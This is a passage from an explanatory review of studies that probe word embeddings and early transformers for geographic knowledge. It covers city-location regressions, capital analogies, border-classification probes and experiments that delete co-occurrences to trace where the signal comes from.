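The first term is the sum of squared differences between predicted and true positions. The second is the ridge penalty on large weights, scaled by the constant α. The penalty is necessary because T contains 900 weights for vectors with 300 entries, while the 124 training cities supply only 372 numbers to fit. The exact value of α mattered little.

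A predicted point usually falls inside or outside the sphere, so the next step is to stretch or shrink it until it lies on the surface. If w is the result and y the true position, the error in kilometres is

g = r × arccos(w · y)

where r is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. The dot product of two points on the unit sphere is the cosine of the angle between them as seen from the Earth's centre. The arccosine recovers the angle, and multiplying an angle in radians by the radius gives the distance along the surface.

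If a city's true position is (1, 0, 0) and the formula predicts (0.6, 0.2, 0.1), the predicted point is 0.64 from the centre. Dividing each coordinate by 0.64 moves the point to about (0.94, 0.31, 0.16). Its dot product with the true position is 0.937, so the angle between them is 0.357 radians, or about 20°, which corresponds to an error of around 2,270 km.

The best vectors in the study had an average error of 12.9 degrees, or about 1,430 km, the distance from London to Rome.

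### Errors for 316 cities

Konkol and colleagues chose the 124 training cities by hand, favouring frequently mentioned ones and spreading them evenly over the map. The table shows some of their results for the other 316 cities, all from vectors with 300 entries. The last column is the share of a city's ten nearest neighbours on the predicted map that are also among its ten nearest in reality.

| Vectors | Mean error (km) | Median error (km) | Correct neighbours |
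|---|---|---|---|
| LSA | 1,437 | 1,159 | 42% |
| fastText | 1,686 | 1,429 | 34% |
| Positive PMI table, compressed | 1,869 | 1,487 | 33% |
| Skip-gram, five-word window | 1,985 | 1,642 | 27% |
| GloVe, 840 billion words | 2,044 | 1,681 | 26% |
| Skip-gram, two-word window | 2,279 | 1,762 | 28% |
| GloVe, 42 billion words | 2,504 | 1,948 | 19% |
| GloVe, 6 billion words | 2,604 | 2,116 | 22% |
| Skip-gram, grammatical contexts | 3,240 | 2,464 | 18% |
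| Random numbers | 10,040 | 10,422 | 3% |

Placing cities at random on the globe gives an average error of 10,007 km, a quarter of the way round the Earth. Vectors of random numbers do no better after the same fitting procedure, so the accuracy in the other rows comes from the word vectors and not from the training coordinates alone. Random placement is easy to beat, though, because most cities are in the half of the world centred on western Europe. Guessing the same spot in the Mediterranean for every city would give a smaller average error.

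The spacing of the training cities provides a stricter comparison. If 124 cities were spread evenly over the inhabited land, neighboring cities would be roughly 1,000 km apart. A method that assigned each test city the position of the geographically nearest training city would have a smaller average error than any row in the table. The regression recovers the right region of the world for most cities, but little finer detail.

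The neighbour score measures whether cities keep their neighbours, which average error does not. Shifting every city 1,500 km east would produce the same average error as moving each one 1,500 km in a random direction, but only the random moves would scramble the neighbourhoods. The two measures mostly agree here. The exception among the GloVe vectors is that going from 6 to 42 billion words reduced the average error by 100 km but made the neighbour score slightly worse.

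Longer vectors improve accuracy up to a point. The average error for GloVe trained on 6 billion words fell from 3,776 km with 50 dimensions to 2,604 km with 300. For LSA, accuracy dropped quickly below 300 dimensions, improved slightly from 300 to 600 and then levelled off. Recchia and Louwerse, using MDS, had found that accuracy peaked at 200 dimensions and was lower at 300. The difference would make sense if the additional dimensions contain a little geographic information and a lot of unrelated information, because a regression can discount the unrelated part, unlike MDS.

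The three skip-gram rows give the cleanest comparison in the table because they differ only in what counted as a word's context. All three sets of vectors come from Levy and Goldberg's *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings* (2014). Ordinary windows produce similar vectors for words that belong to the same topic, while grammatical contexts, such as the verb that a noun is the subject of, produce similar vectors for words that play the same role in a sentence. With the five-word window, the nearest words to "Florida" include Gainesville, Jacksonville and Tampa. With grammatical contexts, they are other states, such as Texas, Louisiana and California. Florida's grammatical similarity to California does not help locate it, and the grammatical vectors had an average error 1,255 km larger than those from the five-word window.

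### Cities that share a name

For most of the vectors, the regression placed about 90% of the cities within 2,500 km of their true positions. The other 10% could be much further off, and Konkol and colleagues investigated why.

There was no clear relationship between how often a city's name occurs in Wikipedia and how large its error is. In the newspaper samples, rarely mentioned cities did tend to be placed less accurately, but some of those names occurred only a handful of times, and Wikipedia has far more text about minor cities. Names that are also ordinary words, such as "Phoenix", which often appears in lower case as the bird, did not have unusually large errors either.

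In the worst cases, which were checked by hand, the main problem was names that also belong to someone or something more famous. Text about "Kobe" is often about the basketball player Kobe Bryant rather than the Japanese port. "Bismarck" is the capital of North Dakota, but Otto von Bismarck gets more attention, and "Montgomery" is a common personal name as well as the capital of Alabama. Cities can also share a name with each other. This does little harm when one of them dominates, as London in England does, but it causes errors for names like Midland, where no single town is much better known than the others.

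The regression assigns a position to any vector, including those of ordinary words. Because it is linear, it places a vector that blends two meanings equally halfway between the positions those meanings would get separately. If the basketball vocabulary around "Kobe" points to the United States and the port vocabulary to Japan, the predicted position may well be in the Pacific.

These errors remained even though the study had removed city names judged ambiguous and all names of more than one word. They are also weak evidence of how much geography the text contains, since the contexts of the port and those of the player might each be perfectly informative if separated. Barenholtz separates such contexts by using entity vectors, each of which represents one identified place rather than the words in its name.

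### What the ranking of methods is worth

LSA's first place surprised Konkol and colleagues, because newer methods usually do better on standard tests of word vectors. This may be because LSA counts words across whole documents, and an encyclopedia article about a city can mention its country, region and neighbours. Skip-gram also improved when its window widened from two words to five, which fits this explanation. However, the study did not test LSA with narrower contexts or the other methods with wider ones.

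The rows differ in training text and settings as well as method, because Konkol and colleagues trained the LSA vectors themselves on Wikipedia but downloaded most of the others ready-made. More text alone reduced GloVe's average error by 560 km, more than twice LSA's lead over fastText. But LexVec, which also compresses a PMI table, did slightly better with 7 billion words of Wikipedia and news than with 58 billion words of general web pages. FastText vectors also include fragments of spelling, so part of their advantage over skip-gram may come from names that look alike rather than from shared contexts.

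Differences like these have misled people before. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, found that much of the apparent superiority of newer methods on word-similarity and analogy tests came from design choices and tuning. Older count-based methods improved by similar amounts when given the same choices, and no method had an overall advantage. The tests did not involve geography, but there is no obvious reason why the same would not apply to it. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) reports that a word's nearest neighbours can change considerably between two sets of vectors. Konkol and colleagues had only one set for most of the configurations they compared.

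The test set is also small enough, at 316 cities, that placing one city 10,000 km further off raises the average error by 32 km. Eight more cases like Kobe would erase LSA's lead over fastText. But LSA also leads on the median and on neighbours, which a few extreme cases can't explain, so its lead is probably real for these cities. The 116 km gap between the compressed PMI table and five-word skip-gram is too small to rank them with any confidence.

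Part of the order holds on a much larger set of places. Barenholtz fitted the same kind of regression to the latitudes and longitudes of places worldwide and tested it on about 6,900 others. Averaged over the two coordinates, R² was 0.50 for GloVe, 0.56 for word2vec and 0.59 for fastText. The comparison did not include LSA, so the evidence for its first place still comes only from the 316 cities.

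The errors in kilometres are less consistent across studies. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, reported average errors of 2,500 to 5,000 km for a range of models, with word2vec often the most accurate. Barenholtz and Konkol et al. both tested 300-dimensional GloVe vectors trained on 6 billion words. The median error was 2,116 km for Konkol's cities and 3,480 km for Barenholtz's places, even though Barenholtz had tens of thousands of training examples. The regressions differ somewhat, since only Konkol's uses a sphere, but the places differ more. Barenholtz's list includes multi-word names, whose vectors are averages, and probably many obscure places. Konkol's contains only cities with single-word names, most of them well known, and excludes names the study recognised as ambiguous.

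## Do word vectors encode countries and their borders?

An atlas shows each city's coordinates and country, as well as the borders between countries. Word vectors probably reflect a city's country more clearly than its position, because text about a city often mentions the country but rarely gives the latitude.

### Paris − France + Italy

The best-known evidence comes from the original word2vec papers. Mikolov and colleagues took the vector for "Paris", subtracted the one for "France", and added the one for "Italy". The word in the vocabulary whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result was "Rome".

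Suppose each vector had only three entries, which measure how often a word appears in text about capital cities, about French things and about Italian things. With invented numbers:

Paris = (3, 5, 0)

France = (1, 5, 0)

Italy = (1, 0, 5)

Paris − France + Italy = (3, 0, 5)

Subtracting France from Paris cancels everything French and leaves (2, 0, 0), the difference between a capital and its country. Adding that difference to Italy gives a vector that is as Italian as Italy and as typical of capitals as Paris, which fits Rome. The calculation doesn't use either country's location. With real vectors, the same step led from Florida to Tallahassee, the state capital.

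Mikolov and colleagues built a test from such questions. It has 8,869 questions about meaning, and more than half of them concern capitals: 506 about well-known ones and 4,524 about a longer list that includes Abuja and Astana. The best skip-gram vectors reached 66.1% accuracy on the questions about meaning. Only the exact word counted as correct, so random guessing from the million-word vocabulary would score close to zero. Capitals are among the easier categories. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) reports 90% accuracy on the well-known ones with skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia and web text.

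### How much of this is just closeness?

Linzen's paper mainly criticizes the test. The usual procedure excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. When Linzen allowed them, the program returned the third word of the question 93% of the time and the second word another 5%, across all 14 categories of the test. For example, asked what Oslo corresponds to if Athens corresponds to Greece, it would typically return "Oslo". The problem may be less severe for capitals than for most categories, since *Abelian Neural Networks* (2021) reports 44% correct for well-known capitals and 26% for the longer list with the question words allowed.

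Excluding the question words hides this problem, because the program then returns the best remaining word, which may be the nearest neighbour of the word it started from. In the invented example, Rome is already the closest word to Italy, so the arithmetic with Paris and France is unnecessary.

Linzen therefore proposed comparing the arithmetic with a program that ignores the first two words and returns the third word's nearest neighbour. *Discrete Word Embedding for Logical Natural Language Understanding* (2020) reports this comparison for capitals, using vectors from word2vec's other design, which predicts a word from the words around it. The nearest neighbour alone was the right answer to 32% of the questions about well-known capitals and 18% of those on the longer list. The full arithmetic scored 97% and 85%, so closeness explains less than half of its success on these questions.

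Reversing the questions, which normally go from a capital to its country, is more damaging to the idea that a fixed step connects the two. If it did, the same step in reverse should lead from the country back to its capital, but accuracy on the well-known capitals in Linzen's tests fell from 90% to 53%. This is probably because a capital has only one country, while a country's vector has many close neighbours, including its other cities and the countries around it. Accuracy on American cities and their states fell even further, from 69% to 17%, partly because several cities in the test can share a state and only one counts as correct.

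The subtraction may also matter less than it seems. Mikolov and colleagues found that adding two vectors gives a word that tends to occur in the contexts of both. For "Vietnam" plus "capital", the closest matches were Hanoi and then Ho Chi Minh City, which is not the capital. By the same logic, "Greece" plus "Oslo" should give a word that is used like a country's name and often appears near Oslo. Linzen found that, for well-known capitals, this plain sum accounted for much more of the accuracy with vectors from ten-word windows than with vectors from two-word windows.

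Still, the full arithmetic beat the simpler methods in every category, so the difference between the first two words contributes something. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar examined this contribution in *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020). If all countries lay in one region of the vector space and all capitals in another, far away, an arrow from any country to any capital would point in roughly the same direction, even one from France to Beijing. Such arrows would help the arithmetic even if the vectors did not record which capital belongs to which country.

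Fournier and colleagues compared arrows between true pairs of words with arrows between shuffled pairs. For word2vec, the average cosine between two arrows was 0.198 for true pairs and 0.170 for shuffled pairs, so most of the agreement in direction did not depend on correct matching. Two true arrows were more parallel than two shuffled ones 56% of the time for word2vec and 62% for GloVe, where chance is 50%. These figures are averages over a group of factual relations that includes capitals and the sounds animals make, so capitals alone could score higher or lower.

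The criticism weakens the claim that there is a precise "capital of" direction more than the claim that the vectors contain geography. If "Rome" is close to "Italy" in the vector space, that already reflects a geographic fact. The vectors also separate countries from cities, and these two properties are enough to answer many of the questions. But someone could know all of these facts about which names belong together without knowing whether Italy is north or south of Norway.

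### Cities, countries and five transformers

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* tested membership and position, and compared word2vec with transformers available in 2021. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard used 249 countries and territories and 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. The transformers, all tiny by current standards, were GPT-2, which processes text from left to right, and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, which use the context on both sides of each word.

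A transformer needs a sentence as input, so the researchers put each name into three neutral sentences, such as "He lives in X", and averaged the activations from the last four layers. For word2vec, they used pretrained Google News vectors.

The researchers trained each probe on a random 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. As a control, they shuffled the answers, so that Lima might get the coordinates of Oslo, and trained the probe again. They did this ten times and averaged the results. A probe that does no better on the real answers than on shuffled ones has not detected geographic information in the vectors.

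The table gives their main results. The first two columns are average cosines between city vectors, and the last two are average errors in locating cities, first with a linear regression and then with a neural network of 100 units.

| | Same country | Different countries | Border accuracy | Error, linear (km) | Error, neural (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.51 | 0.24 | 84.9% | 3,447 | 2,612 |
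| BERT | 0.83 | 0.77 | 85.6% | 3,780 | 4,195 |
| BERT-large | 0.77 | 0.65 | 87.3% | 3,077 | 3,315 |
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 80.8% | 4,498 | 4,613 |
| RoBERTa | 0.92 | 0.89 | 81.7% | 4,148 | 4,278 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.94 | 0.93 | 84.3% | 3,686 | 3,876 |

In every model, cities in the same country have more similar vectors than cities in different countries, and the gap in cosine similarity is by far the largest for word2vec. A larger gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model has more information about countries, because activations in these transformers all point in much the same direction, which pushes every cosine towards 1 and leaves little room for a gap. A difference of 0.01 could still separate same-country pairs from different-country pairs well if the cosines within each group varied even less.

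It is also unclear how much of word2vec's gap is due to countries themselves. Two cities in the same country are usually geographically closer than two cities in different countries, and they usually share a language. A few countries with many cities on the list may also dominate the average, since a country with 300 cities contributes 44,850 pairs, while one with ten contributes 45. Gupta and colleagues' comparison using German and Spanish cities is better evidence of a country effect because it took the true distances into account.

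On coordinates, Liétard and colleagues summarise each result as an error reduction:

error reduction = 1 − (error on real answers) / (error on shuffled answers)

For word2vec with the neural probe, this score is 1 − 2,612 / 7,825 ≈ 0.666. The transformers scored between 0.424 and 0.585 with the same probe. With the linear probe, BERT-large scored highest at 0.555, and word2vec was second at 0.498.

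These scores make the neural probe look better than it was. For all five transformers, its error reduction was higher than the linear probe's, but its errors in kilometres were larger. The score rises when the control does worse, and the neural probe did worse on shuffled answers, probably because it fitted more of the noise. Only word2vec really benefited from the neural probe, which cut its error by more than 800 km. The transformers were probably easier to overfit with about 2,800 training cities, because their vectors have 768 or 1,024 entries, compared with word2vec's 300.

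The linear ranking is not very reliable either. The regression penalised large weights, and Liétard and colleagues used the same penalty for every model without tuning it. If one model's vectors generally have smaller entries, its probe needs larger weights and is penalised more.

Errors for countries ranged from about 3,600 to 5,700 km, larger than those for cities, perhaps because there were only about 200 countries to learn from. Liétard and colleagues call the predictions "relatively accurate continent-wise, but not precise", and conclude that the transformers encoded little more geography than word2vec. That conclusion was fair for the models of 2021, but later transformers have done much better.

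They also tried to predict population. For cities, word2vec had the lowest score with the neural probe (0.507, against 0.624 to 0.707 for the others) and the highest with the linear probe (0.628, against 0.403 to 0.550). For countries, word2vec's linear probe scored −0.242, which means it did worse than the same probe trained on shuffled populations. These scores use squared errors, so the country results depend heavily on what the probe predicts for China and India.

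### What does 85% on borders mean?

The probe received the vectors of two countries and had to decide whether they share a border. With word2vec vectors, it was right 84.9% of the time, compared with 49% when the answers were shuffled. This would be the most precise geographic result in the study if the probe had to distinguish, for example, France's neighbours from other nearby countries, but its task may have been much easier.

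A list of 249 countries and territories contains 30,876 pairs, but only about 300 of them share a land border. If the test had used every pair, always answering "no" would have scored 99%. Since the control scored about 50%, the data must have contained roughly equal numbers of bordering and non-bordering pairs. Liétard and colleagues do not say how they picked the non-bordering pairs.

If the non-bordering pairs were chosen at random, most would be countries on different continents, like France and Fiji. Only about one random pair in five or six is on the same continent, compared with about 95% of bordering pairs. Someone who knew only each country's continent could guess that two countries share a border whenever their continents match. By this rough estimate, they would be right on 95% of the bordering pairs and a little over 80% of the others, or nearly 90% overall, which is better than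 any of the six models.

Islands make the task even easier. About a third of the places on such a list have no land border, so more than half of random pairs include at least one of them. Answering "no" to those pairs and "yes" to everything else would score about 78%, without using any information about which countries are near each other.

If the non-bordering pairs were instead nearby countries like France and Poland, 85% would be impressive. The shuffled control doesn't distinguish between these cases, because shuffling removes the easy patterns along with the hard ones. It shows that the vectors contain something relevant to borders, but vectors that encoded only each country's continent would also pass.

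The training data has a similar problem. The paper describes a random split and does not mention holding out whole countries. If the split was over pairs, the probe could have trained on Germany's borders with France, Poland and Austria before being tested on Germany and Denmark. It could then do fairly well by learning that Germany appears in many bordering pairs and Portugal in few. A stricter test of Germany's borders would train the probe only on pairs that don't include Germany.

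The differences between models mean little. With about 300 bordering pairs and as many non-bordering pairs, a fifth of the data is only about 120 pairs, so the gap between GPT-2 and BERT-large is eight pairs. Liétard and colleagues included this task only for comparison, and took the high scores of all the models as a reason not to rely on such yes-or-no relations.

### Where a boundary runs

Even a perfect score on a fair version of this test would show only that the vectors encode which countries touch, not where the boundary between them is.

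Strasbourg in France and Kehl in Germany face each other across the Rhine. A program could assign both to the right country because one name often appears near "France" and the other near "Germany". It could also learn that France and Germany are neighbours, because text often mentions them together. The program could not infer from either fact that the border follows the river there, or even that the two towns are close to the border.

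The city positions predicted from word vectors are too inaccurate to draw the border between France and Germany, even if each city is also labelled with its predicted country. A line drawn between the French and German labels can be no more accurate than the positions of the cities. France is about 1,000 km across, and the smallest average error in the table is 2,612 km. Even the 1,437 km error that Konkol and colleagues got from latent semantic analysis is larger than the width of France. Plotting the labels at the cities' true coordinates would give a much better line, but then only the country labels would come from the vectors.

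None of these studies tested whether word vectors contain anything about the border itself, so their evidence on countries is about which places belong together. A researcher could test this by removing country names and other national vocabulary from the text, then comparing pairs of towns that are equally far apart, some on the same side of a border and some on opposite sides. The probe would have to predict each town's distance and direction from the border, for stretches of border absent from its training data.

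## Which words and which texts carry the geographic signal?

Text about Mombasa, a port in Kenya, contains several kinds of clue to the city's location. The same passages often mention Kenya, Nairobi or Zanzibar. Words such as "Swahili", "monsoon" and "shilling" appear nearby. "Harbour" is probably spelled with a "u", because Kenyan newspapers use British spelling.

These clues differ in how precisely they fix a location. How often two cities are mentioned together may follow the distance between them quite closely. A country name narrows the location to one country, and climate words suggest a rough latitude. Spelling, like the datelines that worried Louwerse and Zwaan, is a habit of the writer and is related to a place only because of who tends to write about it. A probe's accuracy does not show which of these clues the probe depends on.

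### Cities named together

*Onomastics 2.0* (2013) found a "strikingly high correlation" between the distance separating two cities and the similarity of their links in a co-occurrence network built from Wikipedia. It sorted the city pairs into 1,000 groups by similarity and plotted only the average distance in each group, which hides how much individual pairs vary. The similarity measures also compare everything that two names are linked to, so they don't isolate cases where the two names appear together.

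In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020) isolated spatial language by generating artificial texts. They drew three maps of 20 cities, named A to T, with the cities scattered at random on one, grouped in clusters on another and arranged in a circle on the third. A program then wrote a three-word statement about every city's relation to every other, such as "A north_of B" or, in a separate set, "A near_to B", giving 380 statements per set. Each finished text consisted of 10,000 statements.

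In half of the 12 texts, every statement appeared equally often, so every pair of cities was mentioned together the same number of times. In the other half, statements about neighbouring cities appeared more often. (The formula printed in the paper favours distant cities instead, evidently by mistake.) Avery and colleagues trained four standard models on each text, turned the similarities between cities into a map with multidimensional scaling, and scored the map with bidimensional regression. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across the six texts of each kind. The last row is for a different kind of model.

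| | Equal joint mentions | More for nearby cities |
|---|---|---|
| Latent semantic analysis | 0.20 to 0.41 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
| word2vec | 0.11 to 0.77 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| GloVe | 0.06 to 0.77 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Positive PMI | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Instance-based model | 0.83 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.00 |

When nearby and distant cities appeared together equally often, the standard models produced a statistically significant map in only 2 of 24 attempts. The other 22 correlations averaged 0.26, which is no better than chance. This form of the regression can stretch a map in any direction, so even 20 randomly placed points would typically give a correlation of about 0.3. When nearby cities appeared together more often, 23 of the 24 maps were significant.

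The statements contain plenty of information about the maps, but the standard models fail to recover it because they ignore word order. If A is north of B, the text contains "A north_of B" and "B south_of A" equally often. Both names therefore appear equally often with both relation words, so the counts don't show which city is farther north. The words "near_to" and "far_from" are slightly more useful, because a city in the middle of the map has more near neighbours than one at the edge. But they don't distinguish between two cities at opposite edges.

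The instance-based model stores every statement separately instead of averaging them into one vector per word. To compare A with B, it takes each other word C and checks whether what the text contains about A and C together matches what it contains about B and C together. If A and B are both far from C, for example, that counts towards their being similar. The model recovered all the maps regardless of how often the cities appeared together. It differs from the standard models in how it compares words as well as in how it stores statements. Avery and colleagues designed the comparison through third words specially for the instance-based model, but compared the vectors from most of the standard models by plain cosine.

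In the journal version, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2021) conclude that standard models need place names to co-occur directly, in patterns that match the map. That holds for their generated texts, but those texts don't mention countries, languages or weather, so the result doesn't show whether a model could use such words instead of direct co-occurrences.

### Deleting the joint mentions from real text

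In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) took about 100 million sentences from the web and deleted every one that named a capital together with its country, such as Lisbon with Portugal. They then retrained word2vec and tested it on analogies such as "Paris is to France as Rome is to Italy". In a stricter version, they deleted every sentence that named any two of the capitals and countries on their list, so Lisbon never appeared in a sentence with Madrid or Spain either.

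| Questions answered correctly | Full text | True pairs deleted | All joint mentions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known capitals | 61.7% | 53.0% | 51.4% |
| Longer list of capitals | 49.4% | 31.3% | 30.1% |
| American cities and states | 14.1% | 7.7% | 8.6% |

Most of the accuracy on well-known capitals remained. Lisbon and Portugal both still appeared near "Portuguese" and the names of Portuguese politicians. Accuracy fell by more than a third on the longer list and by almost half on the American cities, perhaps because less other text connects a lesser-known place with its country. The stricter deletion made little further difference in any row.

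Chiang and colleagues used analogies, which test which names belong together, and did not try to predict coordinates. The nearest equivalent for a continuous quantity is an experiment on the months of the year, whose word vectors form a circle with December next to January. Karkada and colleagues took a PMI-like table for 25,000 words of Wikipedia, erased the entries for every pair of months, and compressed the rest into vectors of 1,000 numbers. The months still formed a circle in the right order (excluding "May", which has other meanings). A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but number words such as "one" and "seven" were not.

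"Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and many other words are also seasonal, so many entries in the co-occurrence table carry information about the calendar. Karkada and colleagues expect the same of geography, but they deleted direct joint mentions only for months. They are probably right, because text has at least as many regional words as seasonal ones. If so, direct joint mentions of places are a good source of geographic information in ordinary text, but not a necessary one.

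### Dengue, British spelling and American universities

The October 2026 version of Barenholtz's paper searches for words that carry the geographic signal, without choosing any in advance. For each of 15,923 words, the search computes the cosine between the word's GloVe vector and the vectors of 33,500 place names, then correlates these similarities with the places' latitudes and longitudes.

The strongest correlations reach 0.45. In the embedding space, southern places tend to be closer to words such as "dengue", a tropical disease. Eastern places are closer to British spellings, and western places are closer to the names of American universities.

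The link with dengue has a physical cause, since the mosquitoes that spread the disease need warmth. British spelling separates places by longitude only because English-language writers in Britain, India, Kenya and Australia use it, and all of these countries lie east of the Americas. About 30% of the places on the list are in the Americas, so any word that distinguishes them from the rest will correlate with longitude, even if it can't distinguish Poland from Japan.

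These cues are specific to English text, here English Wikipedia and a collection of news. Text written entirely in the United States would have no contrast in spelling, and Portuguese text would have a different one, separating Brazil from Portugal, Angola and Mozambique. So part of what a probe decodes as longitude is information about who wrote the text. This does not make the probe's predictions less accurate, but it makes them weaker evidence that the vectors describe the layout of the world.

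No single word comes close to giving a place's position, since a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only 20% of the variation in a coordinate. These correlations are also the most extreme from a search through thousands of words, and Barenholtz presents them as a description, not a significance test. They don't show that "dengue" itself matters, because a town can be close to "dengue" when its articles mention related terms such as malaria and monsoons.

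An earlier version of the paper, from March 2026, ran a similar search on 86 well-known cities and their average temperatures. The words most strongly correlated with warm cities included "dengue" (0.62) and "coconut" (0.61). Those for cold cities included "chemist" (−0.67, the strongest), "physicist" and "violinist" (both −0.59). With so few cities, a search through 17,000 words could find correlations of around 0.4 by chance, but these are much stronger. The cold-city words probably appear because Europe has many cold cities and English-language reference works have many biographies of European musicians and scientists.

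The March version also used a shortcut much like the direction-word method of Gatti and colleagues. It subtracted each city's similarity to "warm" from its similarity to "cold", without any training on coordinates. For a list of famous cities, this difference had a correlation of 0.61 with latitude and −0.79 with temperature.

### Taking the country names out

A word can correlate with latitude without the probe relying on it. To test whether the probe relies on a group of words, Barenholtz removed the directions associated with them from the place vectors and refitted the probe.

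For country names, the procedure starts with the GloVe vectors of 68 countries and finds the main directions in which they differ from one another, up to a maximum of 20. If u₁ to u₂₀ are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, a place's vector v becomes

v′ = v − (v · u₁)u₁ − (v · u₂)u₂ − … − (v · u₂₀)u₂₀

With a single direction u = (0.6, 0.8) and a place at v = (2, 1), the dot product is 2, so the new vector is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with u is 0, as it would be for any other place, so a linear probe can no longer use variation along that direction.

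Removing any 20 directions might do some damage, so the result needs a comparison. The March version used random directions. That comparison is too weak, because word vectors are not spread evenly through the space. Twenty random directions out of 300 would contain about 7% of the variation among the place vectors, while the 20 country-name directions contain 17%. The October version instead repeats the procedure with 200 sets of random words that match the country names in number, frequency, capitalisation and vector length.

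Before any words were removed, R² was 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The table shows how much R² fell when each group of words was removed, with the average fall for the matched random words in brackets.

| Directions removed | Fall for latitude | Fall for longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Country names | 0.095 (0.032) | 0.091 (0.055) |
| Regions and continents | 0.053 (0.022) | 0.037 (0.032) |
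| Climate and weather | 0.019 (0.008) | 0.004 (0.008) |
| Culture and language | 0.019 (0.020) | 0.017 (0.029) |
| Compass directions | 0.013 (0.007) | 0.005 (0.013) |
| Economic terms | 0.008 (0.008) | 0.006 (0.009) |

Country names matter most. Removing them hurts latitude prediction three times as much as removing random words, but longitude prediction less than twice as much. Region names and climate words also matter more than random words for latitude, but not for longitude. The other three groups have no clear effect on either.

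The probe keeps about four-fifths of its R² after the country-name directions are removed, but the lost fifth is not a reliable estimate of how much of the signal comes from countries. The names of Kenyan towns still have similar vectors after the removal, because they share contexts like "Kenyan" and "Nairobi" that the 20 directions don't fully cover. The vectors for Norway and Kenya also differ in climate and language, so removing the differences between country names removes some information about weather too. The test shows that the signal is spread widely, but not how much each kind of word contributes.

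Country names looked far more important in the March version, where removing them lowered R² for latitude from 0.71 to 0.30 on a set of 100 large cities. Barenholtz has since dropped this analysis, and the later figures are better evidence. The March probe was trained on only about 80 cities and tested on about 20. A probe trained on so few examples can learn only the strongest cues, so removing those leaves it with little information to use. A probe trained on more than 26,000 examples can also use many weaker cues.

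### Which other facts can a probe recover?

In the March version, Barenholtz tried to predict each city's income per head, population and elevation as well as its position. On the same 20 or so test cities, R² for income was −2.58 with GloVe and −0.97 with word2vec, and R² for population was even lower. These results seem to conflict with earlier work. Barenholtz took them as a sign that probes recover only what shapes the way people write, and that income and population do not shape it.

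Gupta and colleagues predicted facts about countries from word vectors trained on news. Income per head was one of the easiest attributes to predict after position. Its normalized rank score was 0.11, compared with 0.27 for always guessing the average. In a list of about 170 countries, that is a typical error of 19 places instead of 46. Internet use, carbon emissions per head and fertility rates were about as easy to predict. Total national income was harder, at 0.22 compared with 0.34, and so was population, at 0.25 compared with 0.42.

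Gupta and colleagues argue that text reflects some attributes better than others. Writers describe Luxembourg as rich and India as developing, and those descriptions follow income per person. India's total income is much larger than Luxembourg's, but mostly because India has more people, and population has less effect on the words used around a country's name. Gupta and colleagues also suggest that the vectors capture subtle differences in fertility, such as between France and Germany, but a typical error of about 20 places is too large to support that.

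The negative scores in the March version don't refute any of this, because income could still be present in the vectors even if the formula fitted poorly. A score of −2.58 means the squared errors were more than three and a half times those from always guessing the average, so the formula must have fitted its 80 training cities in a way that did not carry over to new ones.

R² is also very unstable with 20 cities. Suppose a probe predicts 19 of them perfectly and misses the last by five standard deviations, perhaps because the city shares its name with a celebrity. In units of the variance, the squared differences from the mean add up to about 20, and the single error contributes 25. R² is then 1 − 25/20 = −0.25, which looks like complete failure. Even without such an outlier, if the true correlation between predicted and actual income were 0.55, a sample of 20 cities could easily give a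 correlation anywhere from 0.14 to 0.80.

Barenholtz acknowledged in the March version that a negative score does not prove a property is absent from the vectors. There is direct evidence that population is present, because Liétard and colleagues recovered it from the word2vec vectors of 3,527 cities.

There is less evidence on whether embeddings capture how rich or expensive individual cities are. In *Semantic projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) placed 50 world cities on a line between words for cheap and words for expensive in GloVe's vector space. The correlation between this order and American volunteers' ratings of the cities' cost was −0.15, indistinguishable from zero. They also planned to test wealth, but the volunteers disagreed too much about which cities were wealthy for their ratings to be a reliable comparison. We can't tell from either result whether a regression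 trained on actual incomes would work for cities.

A country's location partly predicts its income per head. A formula based only on continent would correctly rank most of Europe above most of Africa, and Gupta and colleagues' probe may have predicted income partly in this way. There is less evidence that probes predict latitude from signs of wealth, since removing the economic terms in the October test reduced performance no more than removing random words did.

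## Why can coordinates be read from word vectors by a linear formula?

A linear formula can locate places it wasn't fitted to only if word vectors change with position in a regular way, so that weights learned from Lisbon and Madrid also work for Porto. Vectors that only identify each place would not be enough. Suppose every town had its own axis, with a 1 on that axis and a 0 on all the others. A regression could match any training coordinates by using each town's latitude and longitude as the weights for its axis, but those weights would not help locate a new town.

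Karkada and colleagues derive this regularity from an assumption about text that they call translation symmetry: how far above chance two places co-occur depends only on the distance between them. In symbols,

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

where C can be almost any function. The name comes from the fact that moving both places by the same amount would change nothing. Tobler and Wineburg's gravity formula is a special case, in which C falls with the square of the distance and the number of mentions stands in for a town's size.

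### From the table to the vectors

The theory uses a table that is close to pointwise mutual information (PMI). Its entry for words i and j is

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

M is the excess over chance divided by the average of the actual and chance frequencies. In the invented travel writing, Lisbon and "Portuguese" formed 10 pairs where chance predicted 4.5, so M is 5.5 / 7.25 ≈ 0.76, close to the PMI of 0.80. The two measures differ more for extreme pairs. Words that never co-occur have an M of −2, while their PMI is minus infinity.

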